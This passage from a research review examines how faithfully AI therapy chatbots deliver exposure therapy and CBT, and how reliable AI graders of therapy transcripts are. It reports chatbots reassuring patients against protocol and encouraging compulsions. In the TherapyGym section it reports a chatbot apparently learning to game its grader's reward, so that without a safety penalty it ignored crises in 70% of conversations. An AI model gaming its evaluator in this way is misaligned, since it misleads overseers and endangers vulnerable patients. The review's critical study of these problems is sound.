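Their main example is prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. In its central phase, the patient recounts the traumatic memory without avoiding the fear it brings. The therapist says little and regularly asks the patient to rate their distress. Comforting the patient or drawing their attention back to the room would interrupt the process and teach them that the memory is something to escape from. But developers train models on human judgments of which replies are better (reinforcement learning from human feedback). This training favours replies that soothe people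 and direct them to help.

Suhas BN and colleagues gave four models 250 moments from synthetic exposure sessions and asked each for the therapist's next reply. Three other models judged the replies. In one case, a patient relives a car crash, shaking and unable to move. The reference reply is just a request for a distress rating. Qwen 3.5 instead told the patient "you are currently safe in this room with me" and suggested slow breathing. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gave a similar reply and added a crisis line.

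The judges criticized this premature calming 162 times for Qwen, 139 times for Gemini and 173 times for GPT-OSS-20B, out of about 750 verdicts on each model. They also flagged 274 cases of a model inserting crisis resources into the exercise, only two of them from Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 49 cases, Gemini treated the memory as a present emergency. For example, it told a patient who was recalling a hostage situation to follow the authorities' instructions and find somewhere secure.

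The team then tried a CBT technique in which the model questions an unhelpful thought and offers a more balanced one. The models did this for 146 written cases. The researchers created 29 further versions by adding a statement of distress, such as the patient mentioning thoughts of self-harm.

| Model | Exposure, routine (12 cases) | Exposure, near crisis (175 cases) | CBT, original (146 cases) | CBT, distress added (29 cases) |
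|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.74 |

The exposure columns show the score for therapeutic appropriateness and the CBT columns show the overall score, both from 0 to 1. In exposure, three of the models did clearly worse as the material became more distressing. In the cases near crisis, they still scored at least 0.90 for acknowledging the patient's feelings, but even Sonnet scored only 0.57 for following the exposure protocol.

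Some of these replies are plainly wrong for exposure, however they are scored. It is much less certain that safety training explains them, because the study did not compare any model with a version that lacked such training. All four models had presumably had it, yet they behaved very differently. More reassurance did not go with lower scores either. Sonnet scored best although 34% of its replies contained the phrase "you are safe", while GPT-OSS scored worst and used the phrase in only 1.6%.

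Suhas BN and colleagues also see the same failures in both treatments, but their results for three of the four models don't support this. Qwen and Gemini did poorly in exposure, but the added distress in CBT barely affected them. Sonnet did well in exposure but lost points in CBT. Only GPT-OSS did badly in both, and some of its CBT replies were empty or broke off mid-sentence. The researchers interpret these replies as avoidance of distressing content, though a technical fault could also produce them.

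Different instructions might explain part of the contrast. For CBT, the prompt told the models to stay in the therapist's role and to leave out crisis resources unless danger was imminent. The paper describes no such prompt for exposure. A model that had not been told about the treatment might reasonably try to calm someone shaking with fear, especially since someone alone and in danger could type the same words.

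Sonnet scored lower in CBT mainly because it acknowledged the patient's mention of self-harm and checked on it after completing the exercise. The judges counted this as interference, but a human therapist who heard such a statement would normally ask about it. Qwen and Gemini scored high because they carried on with the exercise, and the judges recorded no safety message from either model in any of the 29 cases. When a patient mentions self-harm, following the exercise more closely may well be worse care.

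The most dramatic scores are the weakest evidence. At the highest level of risk, appropriateness fell to between 0.22 and 0.33 for three models, but this level had only six cases, and one of them, the hostage memory, involved no present danger. The paper also reports two different scores for Sonnet on these six cases, 0.72 and 0.33. No clinician checked any of the replies, and the judges disagreed widely about appropriateness, with GPT-5.4 giving an average of 0.90 and Claude Opus 4.6 giving 0.52.

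The study therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that some models soothe patients when exposure therapy requires them not to. To show that safety training causes this, researchers would need to compare the same model before and after that training, give it clear instructions for exposure, and have clinicians judge the responses.

Some evidence also suggests that a chatbot can support exposure when its developers design it to. *Explore LLM-enabled Tools to Facilitate Imaginal Exposure Exercises for Social Anxiety* (2026) describes a chatbot, built with mental health professionals, that writes vivid scenes of feared situations such as parties and job interviews. Users felt that it helped them prepare for the real situations. This shows that a safety-trained model can produce uncomfortable material on request, though writing a frightening scene is easier than staying with someone who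 is reliving a trauma.

### Steering by the user

Exposure also fails if patients can persuade the chatbot to reassure them. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often seek reassurance that nothing terrible will happen. The standard behavioural treatment, exposure and response prevention, asks them to face the fear without that reassurance. *Reassurance Robots* (2026) examined online posts by people with the disorder. One person found ChatGPT harder to give up than web searches because it could answer their exact worry. Another reported that ChatGPT had stopped answering such questions, and a third that a chatbot had encouraged compulsions. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that a patient cannot count on a chatbot to behave the same way from one conversation to the next.

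Refusing or warning more often would not solve this. *Position* (2025) argues, without testing the claim, that overcautious answers about health can also burden people who have anxiety, many of whom do not know they have a disorder.

Users can steer a chatbot without meaning to. In one session that Iftikhar and colleagues describe, a client believed that her father wished she had never been born. The model named her pain and called it a heavy burden. All three psychologists who reviewed the session thought this reinforced the belief. In motivational interviewing, the reply would probably count as a reflection, but a CBT therapist should also examine whether the belief is true. One of the psychologists also warned that users who are good at prompting could lead a chatbot to give the therapeutic answers they want.

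Persistent pressure from the patient makes a chatbot more likely to depart from the protocol. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that models often overstepped their role during long conversations, most often by promising that everything would be fine, and did so sooner when the simulated patient adapted to their replies. In Kuhlmeier's study, two behavioural activation sessions derailed under milder pressure, when the patient only kept asking questions.

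### Following the method and missing the patient

A chatbot can also fail by following its method too rigidly. Iftikhar and colleagues' 2025 paper extends their earlier comparison of a model with peer counsellors. The counsellors also wrote prompts for Claude 3 and Llama 3 models, and the researchers analysed 18 months of the counsellors' weekly discussions, along with the psychologists' reviews of the 27 recreated sessions.

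The researchers identified 15 ethical risks from these discussions and reviews, one of which is rigid adherence. In several sessions, the model classified completely different thoughts as "black-and-white thinking", a standard CBT label for seeing things in extremes. A psychologist complained that the model reduced a client's experience to definitions from self-help books. In another session, a client from the Global South was sad because breaking a family rule had hurt her mother. The model told her that her worth did not depend on other people's words or actions, which did not address what she was upset about.

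Iftikhar and colleagues call this "high treatment fidelity but low clinical flexibility". If fidelity includes competence, that description overstates the model's fidelity. A therapist names a thinking error to help the patient examine a particular thought, and a label that doesn't fit the thought cannot do this. The model completed the step without achieving its purpose. A coverage checklist would still mark the step as delivered, so it can miss rigid adherence even when coverage is perfect. The AI guide that rejected correct paraphrases in its comprehension checks had a similar fault.

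The other main complaint was again poor collaboration. The models lectured clients and offered solutions before asking for the background. One psychologist observed that therapy stops being shared work when one side does most of the talking. The recreated sessions may exaggerate this problem, but the peer counsellors, who talked to the models live, also found that the models left little room for reflection and gave unnecessary advice.

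One counsellor said she knew enough to redirect the model when it made mistakes. Most patients don't know enough to do this, and they may mistake a lecture for treatment. Iftikhar and colleagues analysed comments and examples rather than counting cases, so their study doesn't show how often any of this happened. The discussions ended in October 2024, so these specific faults may be less common in newer models.

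### Causes that researchers have tested, and causes they have only proposed

Of the possible explanations, conversation length has the most experimental support, though the experiments were not about therapy. Canaverde and colleagues showed that models follow rules of style and format less accurately as a conversation continues. The late peaks in ARC's drift are consistent with this, but length cannot be the main reason its sessions differed. Exploring Your Past was slightly longer than physical wellness (21 turns against 20, counting both speakers) but had about a twelfth of the drift. ARC's sessions were also much shorter than the 50-turn conversations in which Canaverde and colleagues measured the largest losses. The tasks ARC had to do at each stage probably mattered more than length. Cheng and colleagues' results do not isolate the effect of length, because the pressure on the models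 also increased as the conversations went on.

Training chatbots to please users may make them depart from the protocol, but nobody has tested this directly. Menzel and colleagues proposed it as a reason models validate users more than they challenge them, and Suhas BN and colleagues make a similar argument about safety. The explanation is consistent with ARC's unrequested tips and with the model's response to the woman who felt unwanted. Huang and colleagues changed a model's behaviour by training it for CBT fidelity, which shows that training can improve delivery, but not that the original training caused the departures.

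A chatbot may also depart from the protocol, especially by leaving things out, because nothing records which steps it has completed. ARC's prompt listed the required components, but no separate part of the system tracked which ones ARC had delivered. Viranda and colleagues suggest adding such a record but acknowledge that they did not establish why ARC omitted components. In the closest test of this idea, Wasenmüller and colleagues found that a chatbot with separate models for judging progress and choosing the next section followed its script more often than a single model did. They measured whether the sections came in a permitted order, but not how much of the treatment the patient received.

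Viranda and colleagues tested whether personalization reduces fidelity by checking whether coverage was lower in sessions where ARC drew more on the participant's background. They found no significant association between personalization and either kind of coverage, even after accounting for conversation length. But ARC made little use of personal details in any session, so a chatbot that adapts more strongly could still omit parts of the protocol. An experiment could settle this by varying the amount of personal information in the prompt while keeping the required components the same.

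## Using a language model to do the grading

Viranda and colleagues could check 449 sessions for omissions only because a language model did most of the coding. Experts usually don't have time to code that many. Pillai and colleagues note that reviewing a therapy session often takes longer than the session itself. Their trial of CBT for people with psychosis and related disorders produced 318 usable sessions of about an hour each. One expert would have needed at least eight working weeks to review them all, and the trial's two supervisors rated 30 sessions.

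Chatbots make the shortage of human raters worse, because one system can hold more conversations in a day than a team of clinicians could read in a year. An AI grader, a language model that scores transcripts against a rubric or coding manual, could score them all. But its scores are useful only if they agree with those of good human raters, and published comparisons have given mixed results.

### How an AI grader works

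In the simplest design, software sends a model the transcript and the rubric, and the model returns a score with a short justification. deBettencourt and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, sending each conversation in a separate request with the same prompt. Huang and colleagues added examples of what a therapist might say to show each skill, and their grader returned 11 CTRS scores and four yes-or-no safety flags at once. Viranda and colleagues' grader, GPT-5.4-mini, labelled every turn. It received the coding manual, the session's protocol and four human-labelled sessions of the same type.

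Developers also have to decide how many items the model scores at a time and whether it looks for evidence before scoring. Suppose the item is "discusses what might prevent the planned activity" and the transcript is the young woman's cheerful conversation about swimming. If the model scores first, it may give credit because the session reads well, then justify the score by citing the chatbot's sympathetic response to her tiredness. Requiring the model to first quote the line where the chatbot asked about obstacles makes a 0 more likely, because the transcript has no such line.

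### Equal averages and weak ranking

GPT-4o's grades in the intrusive-memory study averaged 4.08 out of 6, compared with 4.01 for the two human graders. Its grades differed from the human grades by an average of 0.34 points. The rank correlation, which measures how similarly two graders order the participants, was 0.52, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. deBettencourt and colleagues conclude that AI grading offers a scalable alternative to human grading.

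The first two figures are less impressive than they look, because nearly all the participants had scores close to 4. In the invented example below, the AI grader makes exactly the same errors in both groups, but the participants' scores vary much more in the second group.

| Participant | Similar: humans | Similar: AI | Varied: humans | Varied: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.6 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
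| B | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| C | 4.0 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| D | 4.2 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| E | 4.4 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| Average | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Mean absolute error | | 0.24 | | 0.24 |
| Rank correlation | | 0.5 | | 1.0 |

In the first group, the AI grader gives the worst-taught participant a middling score and ranks C last. Giving everyone a 4 would also produce a mean absolute error of 0.24.

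Something similar seems to have happened in the real study. The confidence interval around the human average implies a standard deviation of about 0.46 points between participants. A program that gave everyone 4.01 would therefore have had a root-mean-square error (which gives large misses extra weight) of about 0.46. GPT-4o's error was 0.44. GPT-4o did pick up some real differences between participants, since its rank correlation with the human scores was 0.52. If the scores were roughly bell-shaped, this means GPT-4o would agree with the humans on which of two randomly chosen participants had the better instruction about two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time for guessing.

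These figures also compare each participant's average over four or five conversations, and averaging cancels some of the errors. The paper gives no agreement figure for single conversations, so we can't tell how well GPT-4o graded the one that taught mental rotation. There is also no human benchmark, because the paper reports only a joint score from the two human graders. A second pair of people might have achieved agreement close to 0.52 or well above it.

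### The drift that a grader missed

Viranda and colleagues checked their grader more thoroughly. Three people first coded 60 sessions and refined the manual. The team gave the grader 24 of those sessions as examples and tested it on the other 36, where it reached a kappa of 0.70 against the human labels. A colleague who had not helped create those labels then coded 12 new sessions, and the first author settled doubtful cases, both without seeing the grader's output.

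In the 12 new sessions, the humans labelled 30 turns as drift. The grader found 15 of them and raised no false alarms. Two standard measures describe this:

Precision = correct drift labels ÷ all the grader's drift labels = 15 ÷ 15 = 100%

Recall = correct drift labels ÷ all the humans' drift labels = 15 ÷ 30 = 50%

The problem does not show up in the kappa of 0.70 because that figure is calculated across all the labels, and most turns have ordinary ones such as assessment or reflection. A grader can do well on those turns and still miss half of the departures from the protocol.

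The grader labelled 455 of ARC's 4,338 turns as drift, or 10.5%. If its precision and recall were the same in all the sessions as in those 12, the true figure would be:

455 × 1.00 ÷ 0.50 = 910 turns, or 21%

That assumption is uncertain because recall was estimated from only 30 turns. Recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 69%, which would put the true drift rate between 15% and 34%. The range should be wider, since turns from the same session tend to resemble each other. In the 36 earlier test sessions, the grader's average drift rate was 2 percentage points above the humans', so it didn't undercount drift overall. But the ICC was only 0.22, so the grader often placed the drift in the wrong sessions. The true rate could therefore be close to 10.5% or twice that.

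Comparisons between session types are uncertain too. ARC appeared to drift about twelve times as often in physical wellness as in Exploring Your Past, but this ratio is accurate only if the grader missed a similar share of the drift in both. The grader also listed where each stretch of drift began and ended, but the list did not consistently match its turn labels, so the team discarded the list.

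The grader agreed more closely with the humans on coverage, which is the basis for the study's main finding. In the 12 new sessions, the ICC was 0.82 for the required stages and 0.74 for the treatment components. The grader's component coverage averaged 6 points lower than the humans', a gap that could be due to chance. Even if the gap were real, ARC would have delivered only about 60% of the components in physical wellness, rather than 54%. The grader was less accurate in the 36 earlier sessions, where it agreed with the humans 80% of the time on whether a component was present (kappa 0.50).

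### Grading real therapy sessions

Most AI graders have scored short, tidy conversations with chatbots. Pillai and colleagues instead used transcripts of hour-long sessions between human therapists and patients with serious mental illness. They used three fairly small open-weight models that could run on local computers, which kept the transcripts private.

They varied how many of the scale's 60 items the model scored at once, from six to all 60, and compared three procedures. In the first, the model scored each item and then explained the score. In the second, it extracted relevant passages and compared them with the item before scoring it. The third added a critic, a second model call that reviewed the scores and requested revisions.

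The best overall setup was Qwen3.5-9B scoring six items at a time, with evidence first. Its balanced accuracy was 72%, up from 61% when it scored all 60 items at once. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on items the therapist handled properly and its accuracy on items the therapist did not, so guessing gives 50%. The model's agreement with the experts reached a kappa of 0.46, compared with 0.71 between the two experts.

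The larger Gemma 4 model did best with the full 60-item scale and a critic (kappa 0.50), so splitting the scale does not help every model. It still needed to look for evidence before scoring. When it scored first and explained afterwards, its balanced accuracy was only 52% to 58%.

The team tried 45 combinations of model, grouping and procedure on the same 30 sessions, and acknowledges that it used those sessions to choose its configuration. The best of 45 will usually look somewhat better than it is. A more independent test used 102 sessions from a second trial, in which a single therapist delivered either CBT or supportive conversation. The grader scored the CBT sessions significantly higher on four of five CBT skills, the exception being guided discovery. In the first trial, scores for social skills training rose from 1.3 to 3.2 out of 6 in weeks 7 and 8, when the manual schedules it.

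These results show that the grader's scores depend on the content of a session. But counting mentions of homework might be enough to tell CBT from supportive conversation, and telling good CBT from poor CBT is much harder.

Pillai and colleagues also show how to correct a biased grader with a modest number of human ratings:

Corrected average = AI average on unrated sessions + (human average − AI average on rated sessions)

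Suppose an AI grader credits therapists with 80% of items in the sessions that experts did not rate. If it gave 75% in the sessions where the experts gave 65%, it was 10 percentage points too generous, so the corrected estimate is 70%. For the chosen Qwen configuration, the correction was only 1 percentage point. The larger Gemma model gave far too much credit when it scored before explaining, and the correction lowered its average by 24 to 28 points.

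The correction works for an average but not for individual scores. Qwen's average was almost exactly right even though its scores on particular items often differed from the experts'. Pillai and colleagues therefore recommend using the grader to decide which sessions an expert should review, and say that nobody should use it to judge a clinician's competence without human review.

### Locating the steps in a recording

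All these graders use only text, so they miss tone of voice and pauses. In *Fine-Tuning Large Audio-Language Models with LoRA for Precise Temporal Localization*, BN, Sherrill and colleagues (2025) trained a model on audio and transcripts of prolonged exposure sessions. The model estimates when the therapist starts and stops introducing the exposure, guiding the patient through the memory, and discussing it afterwards. Those times could show, for instance, whether a therapist cut the exposure short.

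Across 308 real sessions, 47 of which served as the test set, the model's average error in locating the boundary was 5.3 seconds. The error was small partly because the model searched only a 30-second clip known to contain the boundary, at a random position, rather than a whole session, which averaged 66 minutes. Always guessing the middle of the clip would give an average error of 7.5 seconds. With two-minute clips, the model's error grew to about 20 seconds, compared with 30 for guessing the middle.

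The researchers also left out sessions without valid labels for all three steps, so the model was trained only to locate steps that are present. It cannot yet detect when a therapist or voice assistant skipped one. The reference times came from another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Trained raters checked its labels and, in a sample of 30 sessions, found 94.4% of the times accurate to within 5 to 10 seconds, a tolerance as large as the error the study reports.

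### Scoring the CTRS and training on the scores

Huang and colleagues built an AI grader for the CTRS as part of TherapyGym, a system for testing and training therapy chatbots. They compared three models with licensed CBT practitioners on 116 short conversations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed most closely with the practitioners, with an average rank correlation of 0.56 over nine items. The two practitioners' scores correlated at about 0.61 on the same items, though both practitioners rated only a fifth of the conversations.

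That puts the grader close to human agreement on average, but its results varied between items. The correlation was 0.67 for collaboration and only 0.30 for setting an agenda, which should be one of the easier skills to see in a transcript. Adding short examples of each skill to the prompt helped a little. Adding whole conversations with their human scores cut the correlation to 0.24, perhaps because the prompt became too long.

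The figure of 0.56 is not clearly better than GPT-4o's 0.52 in the intrusive-memory study, because Huang and colleagues' conversations came from seven models of very different quality, and performances that differ a lot are easier to rank.

They then used the grader to train a chatbot, a small model called Qwen3-4B. After each practice conversation with a simulated patient, the software calculated a reward:

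Reward = weighted sum of nine CTRS scores − penalties for safety violations

The chatbot held several conversations with each simulated patient, and training made its replies from the higher-scoring ones more likely. Each score mattered only in comparison with the scores of other conversations with the same patient, so a grader that scored every conversation too high by the same amount would do no harm. But if the grader gave higher scores to the wrong kind of reply, it would train the chatbot to produce more of them.

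The grader's average score for the chatbot rose from 0.16 to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is poor evidence of improvement because the same grader supplied the training reward, so the chatbot may have learned to produce responses that the grader scores highly rather than how to deliver CBT. Huang and colleagues therefore asked clinicians to rate conversations without knowing which version had produced them. The clinicians' average rose from 0.10 to 0.60, so most of the gain was real, as measured by the scale. However, the starting score was very low, partly because the chatbot's only instructions were to act as a professional CBT therapist and be colloquial and concise. A detailed prompt might have produced some of the gain without training.

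The clinicians' published ratings also cover only the nine items in the reward. Guided discovery wasn't one of them, so the ratings don't show whether the trained chatbot improved at it.

The safety ratings give some reason for concern. Before training, the grader and the clinicians both found a violation rate of 0.38. After training, the grader's rate was 0.13 and the clinicians' was 0.20. A chatbot that learns to avoid the violations the grader detects would produce this pattern. But the published rates suggest that the test used only about ten conversations, in which case the gap is three violations.

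In another run, the team removed the safety penalty. By the grader's count, violations rose to 0.43, and the chatbot failed to deal with a crisis in 70% of conversations, compared with 10% with the penalty. Its score for understanding the patient was higher without the penalty (0.87 against 0.77). Huang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot had learned to "game" the skill scores. That may be part of the explanation, but successful gaming would not have lowered its average skill score, which fell without the penalty. A chatbot can score well for understanding while ignoring a crisis, so a fidelity score cannot replace a safety check.

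Developers can run into the same problem without training a model if they revise a prompt until the AI grader's score goes up. This also fits the chatbot to the grader, only more slowly. They can still use the score to guide their work, but they need different evidence to show that the work succeeded.

### Shared blind spots and fluent text

GPT-4o graded a guide that ran on GPT-4, and GPT-5.4-mini graded an assistant that ran on GPT-4o. All of these are OpenAI models, and a grader might give higher scores to models from the same developer.

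Suhas BN and colleagues tested whether judges score models from their own company too highly. In their study of exposure therapy, three models from different companies judged the replies. All three ranked Claude Sonnet 4.6 first, including Claude Opus 4.6, which gave it an overall score of 0.83 and the other three models an average of 0.61. After allowing for each judge's strictness and each model's average score, Opus scored Sonnet only about 0.04 points higher than expected. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each scored their own company's model about 0.04 to 0.05 points lower than expected. Huang and colleagues' grader, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed no obvious bias towards itself either, since it ranked itself fourth of eight models.

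Besides the risk of favouritism, related models may misread a conversation in the same way. The AI guide sometimes encouraged participants to copy its wording, and if GPT-4 mistook a copied sentence for understanding, GPT-4o could easily do the same when grading. Only people who know the treatment can catch an error that all the models make, because comparing scores between model families would not expose it.

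Scores also depend heavily on which model does the grading. Opus gave Qwen 3.5 an overall score of 0.60, while GPT-5.4 gave the same replies 0.88. Suhas BN and colleagues attribute the gap to Opus grading on the demands of exposure therapy while GPT-5.4 rewarded warmth. A developer who had used only GPT-5.4 would have concluded that Qwen was nearly ready.

The three AI graders agreed most on the most superficial quality, whether the reply acknowledged the patient's distress (kappa 0.87). They agreed much less on whether the reply was therapeutically appropriate (kappa 0.27), and no better than chance on whether it avoided false reassurance, which was central to the study. Agreement between AI graders may therefore mean only that they all detected the same obvious feature.

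Kuhlmeier's chatbot prints the name of each phase as it goes, and a chatbot may also write "now that we've looked at what might get in the way" without having done so. A grader that doesn't check for the step itself could count either as delivery. Developers should remove phase labels before grading and require the grader to quote the words that carried out the step.

### What would justify grading without people

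The evidence needed depends on how the grades will be used. To track a chatbot's average fidelity score from month to month with less human work, a developer could use an AI grader corrected with human ratings of a random sample, as Pillai and colleagues did. People have to rate a new sample whenever the chatbot, the grader or the kind of patient changes, because a correction for one chatbot may be wrong for the next.

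Letting an AI grader clear individual sessions with no human check requires much more evidence. At least two clinicians should independently score new sessions from the same chatbot, and researchers should publish each clinician's scores. The AI grader would need to agree with each clinician about as well as the clinicians agree with each other, on single sessions and on every core component. It should also match the clinicians' scores clearly better than a program that gives every session the average score.

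Researchers need to test the grader's recall for serious faults separately. To estimate it to within about 10 percentage points, they would need roughly 100 turns that humans had labelled as drift. At ARC's rate of drift, they would have to code 50 to 100 complete sessions, several times more than the 12 in Viranda and colleagues' independent check. Rare faults, such as a missed mention of suicide, would take far too many ordinary sessions to find. Researchers could instead plant them in transcripts, along with steps that the chatbot announces but never delivers, and count how many the grader catches.

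None of the graders described here has passed such a test. Several ran on models that newer ones have surpassed. A current model might do considerably better, but only another comparison with human raters would show whether it does.

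## Whether a faithfully delivered session helps the patient

Researchers rate fidelity because they expect patients to do better when treatment follows the manual. The evidence for this link is surprisingly weak for human therapists, and the main chatbot trials did not test it.

### Small correlations among human therapists

*Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome* (Webb, DeRubeis and Barber, 2010) combined the results of 36 studies. The correlation with patients' improvement was 0.02 for adherence and 0.07 for competence, and neither was reliably different from zero. If the true correlation for competence were 0.07, competence would account for about half of one percent of the variation in how much patients improve.

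Two later reviews found slightly more. Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar (2019), in *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis*, covered 35 studies of children and adolescents. Power, Noble and colleagues (2022), in *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes*, covered 62 studies of adults. They separated studies that allowed for differences between therapists from those that did not. This matters because a warm, persuasive therapist may get high competence ratings and good results without one causing the other.

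| Review | Adherence | Competence | Combined measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and colleagues, mainly adults | 0.02 | 0.07 | – |
| Collyer and colleagues, children and adolescents | 0.10* | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Power and colleagues, therapist differences ignored | 0.06 | 0.17* | 0.15* |
| Power and colleagues, therapist differences allowed for | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.23* |

The figures are correlations with outcome, and an asterisk marks those that were statistically significant.

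The competence correlation was nearly zero in the studies that allowed for differences between therapists. But there were only seven, and their 95% confidence interval ran from −0.15 to 0.21, so they don't rule out a correlation of 0.17. The highest correlation, 0.23, was for the combined measure, and is about as large as the correlations between outcome and the therapeutic relationship that Waller and Turner cite. But it comes from only three studies, and Power and colleagues warn that researchers define the combined measure inconsistently.

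Fidelity may matter more in some treatments than in others. In Power and colleagues' review, the correlation between competence and outcome was 0.34 for anxiety disorders and negative for substance use. *Treatment specific competence predicts outcome in cognitive therapy for social anxiety disorder* (Ginzburg, Bohn and colleagues, 2012) used a competence scale written specifically for the treatment being studied. Competence clearly predicted patients' improvement, which separate assessors judged. A scale that covers a treatment's specific techniques may detect differences that a general CBT scale misses.

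Results from routine care are less encouraging. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* followed 85 patients of 29 therapists in Stockholm. The patients improved a good deal, but neither the therapists' adherence nor their competence predicted who improved. *A secondary exploratory study of associations between patient- and clinician-reported clinical outcomes* (2025) also found no association between fidelity and outcome in four treatments for psychosis.

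### Why the correlations may be too low

Webb and colleagues acknowledge the simplest explanation, which is that adherence and competence do little to relieve symptoms. Another is that the studies had little ability to detect an effect. Clinical trials select, train and supervise their therapists, so few deliver the treatment badly. The ratings also contain a lot of error, and raters see only some of the sessions, about a third on average in Power and colleagues' review.

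These two problems can hide a sizeable effect. In the example below, the true correlation between competence and outcome is 0.30 in ordinary practice. The ratings there have a reliability of 0.59, the figure from the early study of the CTRS. In the trial, therapists' true skill varies half as much, but the raters' errors are the same size.

| | Correlation with outcome |
|---|---|
| Ordinary practice, perfect ratings | 0.30 |
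| Ordinary practice, real ratings | 0.23 |
| Trial with similar therapists, real ratings | 0.08 |

The last figure is close to what Webb and colleagues found. This shows only that a result near zero is weak evidence that competence is unimportant, not that the true correlation is 0.30.

Fidelity ratings can be poor. In the Stockholm study, patients and therapists both rated how closely the whole treatment had followed CBT, and their ratings showed no agreement (ICC −0.14). Patients gave higher ratings than therapists did.

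Outcomes may also not improve steadily as fidelity rises. Collyer and colleagues cite a review suggesting that outcomes stop improving much once providers deliver 60% to 80% of a programme. If so, a trial in which every therapist exceeds that level will show no correlation, even though delivering 30% would have led to worse outcomes. Power and colleagues cite a study of drug counselling in which moderate adherence went with better outcomes than low or high adherence. *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation* reports that Branson and colleagues found no steady relationship between competence and outcome in CBT, but that the most competent tenth of therapists had the best results and the least competent tenth had the worst.

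An overall fidelity score can also combine helpful components with harmful ones. Collyer and colleagues describe a study of group counselling in which encouraging young people reduced their anxiety, while challenging them made aggression and school results worse.

Finally, good therapists adjust to their patients. A therapist may leave the manual because a patient is getting worse, or return to it because the patient is ready. In *Treatment Adherence*, Owen and Hilsenroth (2014) studied 70 patients in psychodynamic therapy, which explores feelings and patterns in relationships. They measured how much each therapist's adherence varied during one patient's treatment. Outcomes tended to be better when adherence varied more, and this variation accounted for about 10% of the differences in outcome between patients. But raters scored only three phases of each treatment, and the study can't show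 whether flexibility helped or whether therapists found it easier to be flexible with patients who were already improving.

These findings shouldn't reassure anyone whose chatbot skips steps. Power and colleagues excluded treatment delivered by internet or telephone, and most of the therapists in these studies were trained and supervised. Viranda and colleagues' voice assistant delivered only 54% of the required components in its physical wellness sessions, which may be below the range most of these studies covered. A therapist may also omit a step for a good clinical reason, whereas nothing suggests the assistant did.

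Correlations between fidelity and outcome within a single chatbot's sessions would be misleading for another reason. Kuhlmeier's chatbot stopped following the protocol when patients doubted it or kept asking questions. If such patients are also less likely to recover, low fidelity will correlate with poor outcomes even if the missing steps would have made no difference.

### The intrusive-memory trial

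In deBettencourt and colleagues' trial, participants who played the falling-block game logged an average of 11.62 intrusive memories over the following week, compared with 21.00 for those who listened to the podcast. This difference of 0.49 standard deviations (p = 0.01) was the one result the team had predicted. The effect lasted through the week. At the end of the laboratory session, however, the two groups reported similar numbers of intrusive memories in a task that showed them blurred stills from the film.

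The result is good evidence that the procedure reduced intrusive memories in healthy volunteers. It provides little evidence about the AI guide's fidelity, because the trial did not vary it. Both groups used the guide, with almost identical scores, but they did different tasks. The game group also had an extra conversation with the guide, an imbalance that deBettencourt and colleagues acknowledge.

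The trial also had no group with a human guide. deBettencourt and colleagues instead compare their 45% reduction with reductions of 52%, 54% and 70% in earlier laboratory studies with human guides, and call the results similar. But by a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 15% to 65%. The AI-guided version could therefore be as effective as most of the human-guided ones or much less effective. The studies also differed in their participants and procedures, so even a precise figure would not show whether an AI guide works as well as a human one.

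The main paper reports no comparison between the grade for each participant's game conversation and the number of memories that participant later logged. With only 50 people in the game group, such a comparison would probably have missed any correlation smaller than about 0.4. Detecting the correlation of 0.17 that Power and colleagues found for competence would take about 270 people.

The trial does show that the guide's instructions were good enough for the treatment to work on average, but not how much they contributed.

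### Therabot and the waiting list

Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues tested a generative chatbot called Therabot in a randomized trial published in 2025. Its developers had trained it on dialogues between therapists and patients that experts wrote using CBT principles. The 210 participants had depression, generalized anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. Some used Therabot for four weeks with daily reminders and could continue for another four weeks without them. The others joined a waiting list.

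Symptoms fell more in the Therabot group than in the waiting-list group at four and eight weeks, for all three problems. People used the chatbot for an average of about six hours and rated their relationship with it about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with a therapist.

A waiting list controls for the passage of time but not for attention, daily reminders or the expectation of getting better. A friendly chatbot that delivered no CBT might have produced some of the same improvement. Comparing Therabot with such a chatbot would show how much the CBT added.

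The trial's listed outcomes were symptoms, the relationship with the chatbot, engagement and satisfaction. They didn't include a fidelity rating, so the results don't show which parts of CBT participants received, or whether those who received more CBT improved more.

Staff also supervised the conversations. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and corrected Therabot 13 times for inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. If about half of the participants had access to the chatbot, they sent roughly 26,000 messages, so staff corrected about one reply in 2,000. This rate does not measure how often Therabot drifted from a treatment protocol, because staff were not checking for that. The trial's results also may not apply to an unsupervised chatbot.

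The most useful next step would be to score a random sample of the existing conversations. That could show what the chatbot delivered without recruiting anyone new, but not which parts caused the improvement.

### Recovery among Limbic's users

After their randomized trial, Rollwage and colleagues analyzed 19,674 transcripts from 8,920 people who used Limbic's app in everyday life. Some were members of the public in North America who wanted wellbeing support. Others were patients of NHS Talking Therapies, England's public service for depression and anxiety, who used the app alongside treatment with a human therapist. Over about ten weeks, 52% of users with the highest exposure to the company's clinical reasoning layer recovered, compared with 33% of those with lower exposure.

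The layer is most active in structured sessions, so users who chose to complete more exercises got more exposure to it. Nobody assigned exposure levels, and the users who completed more exercises may also have been more motivated, less severely ill or more likely to keep seeing their therapist.

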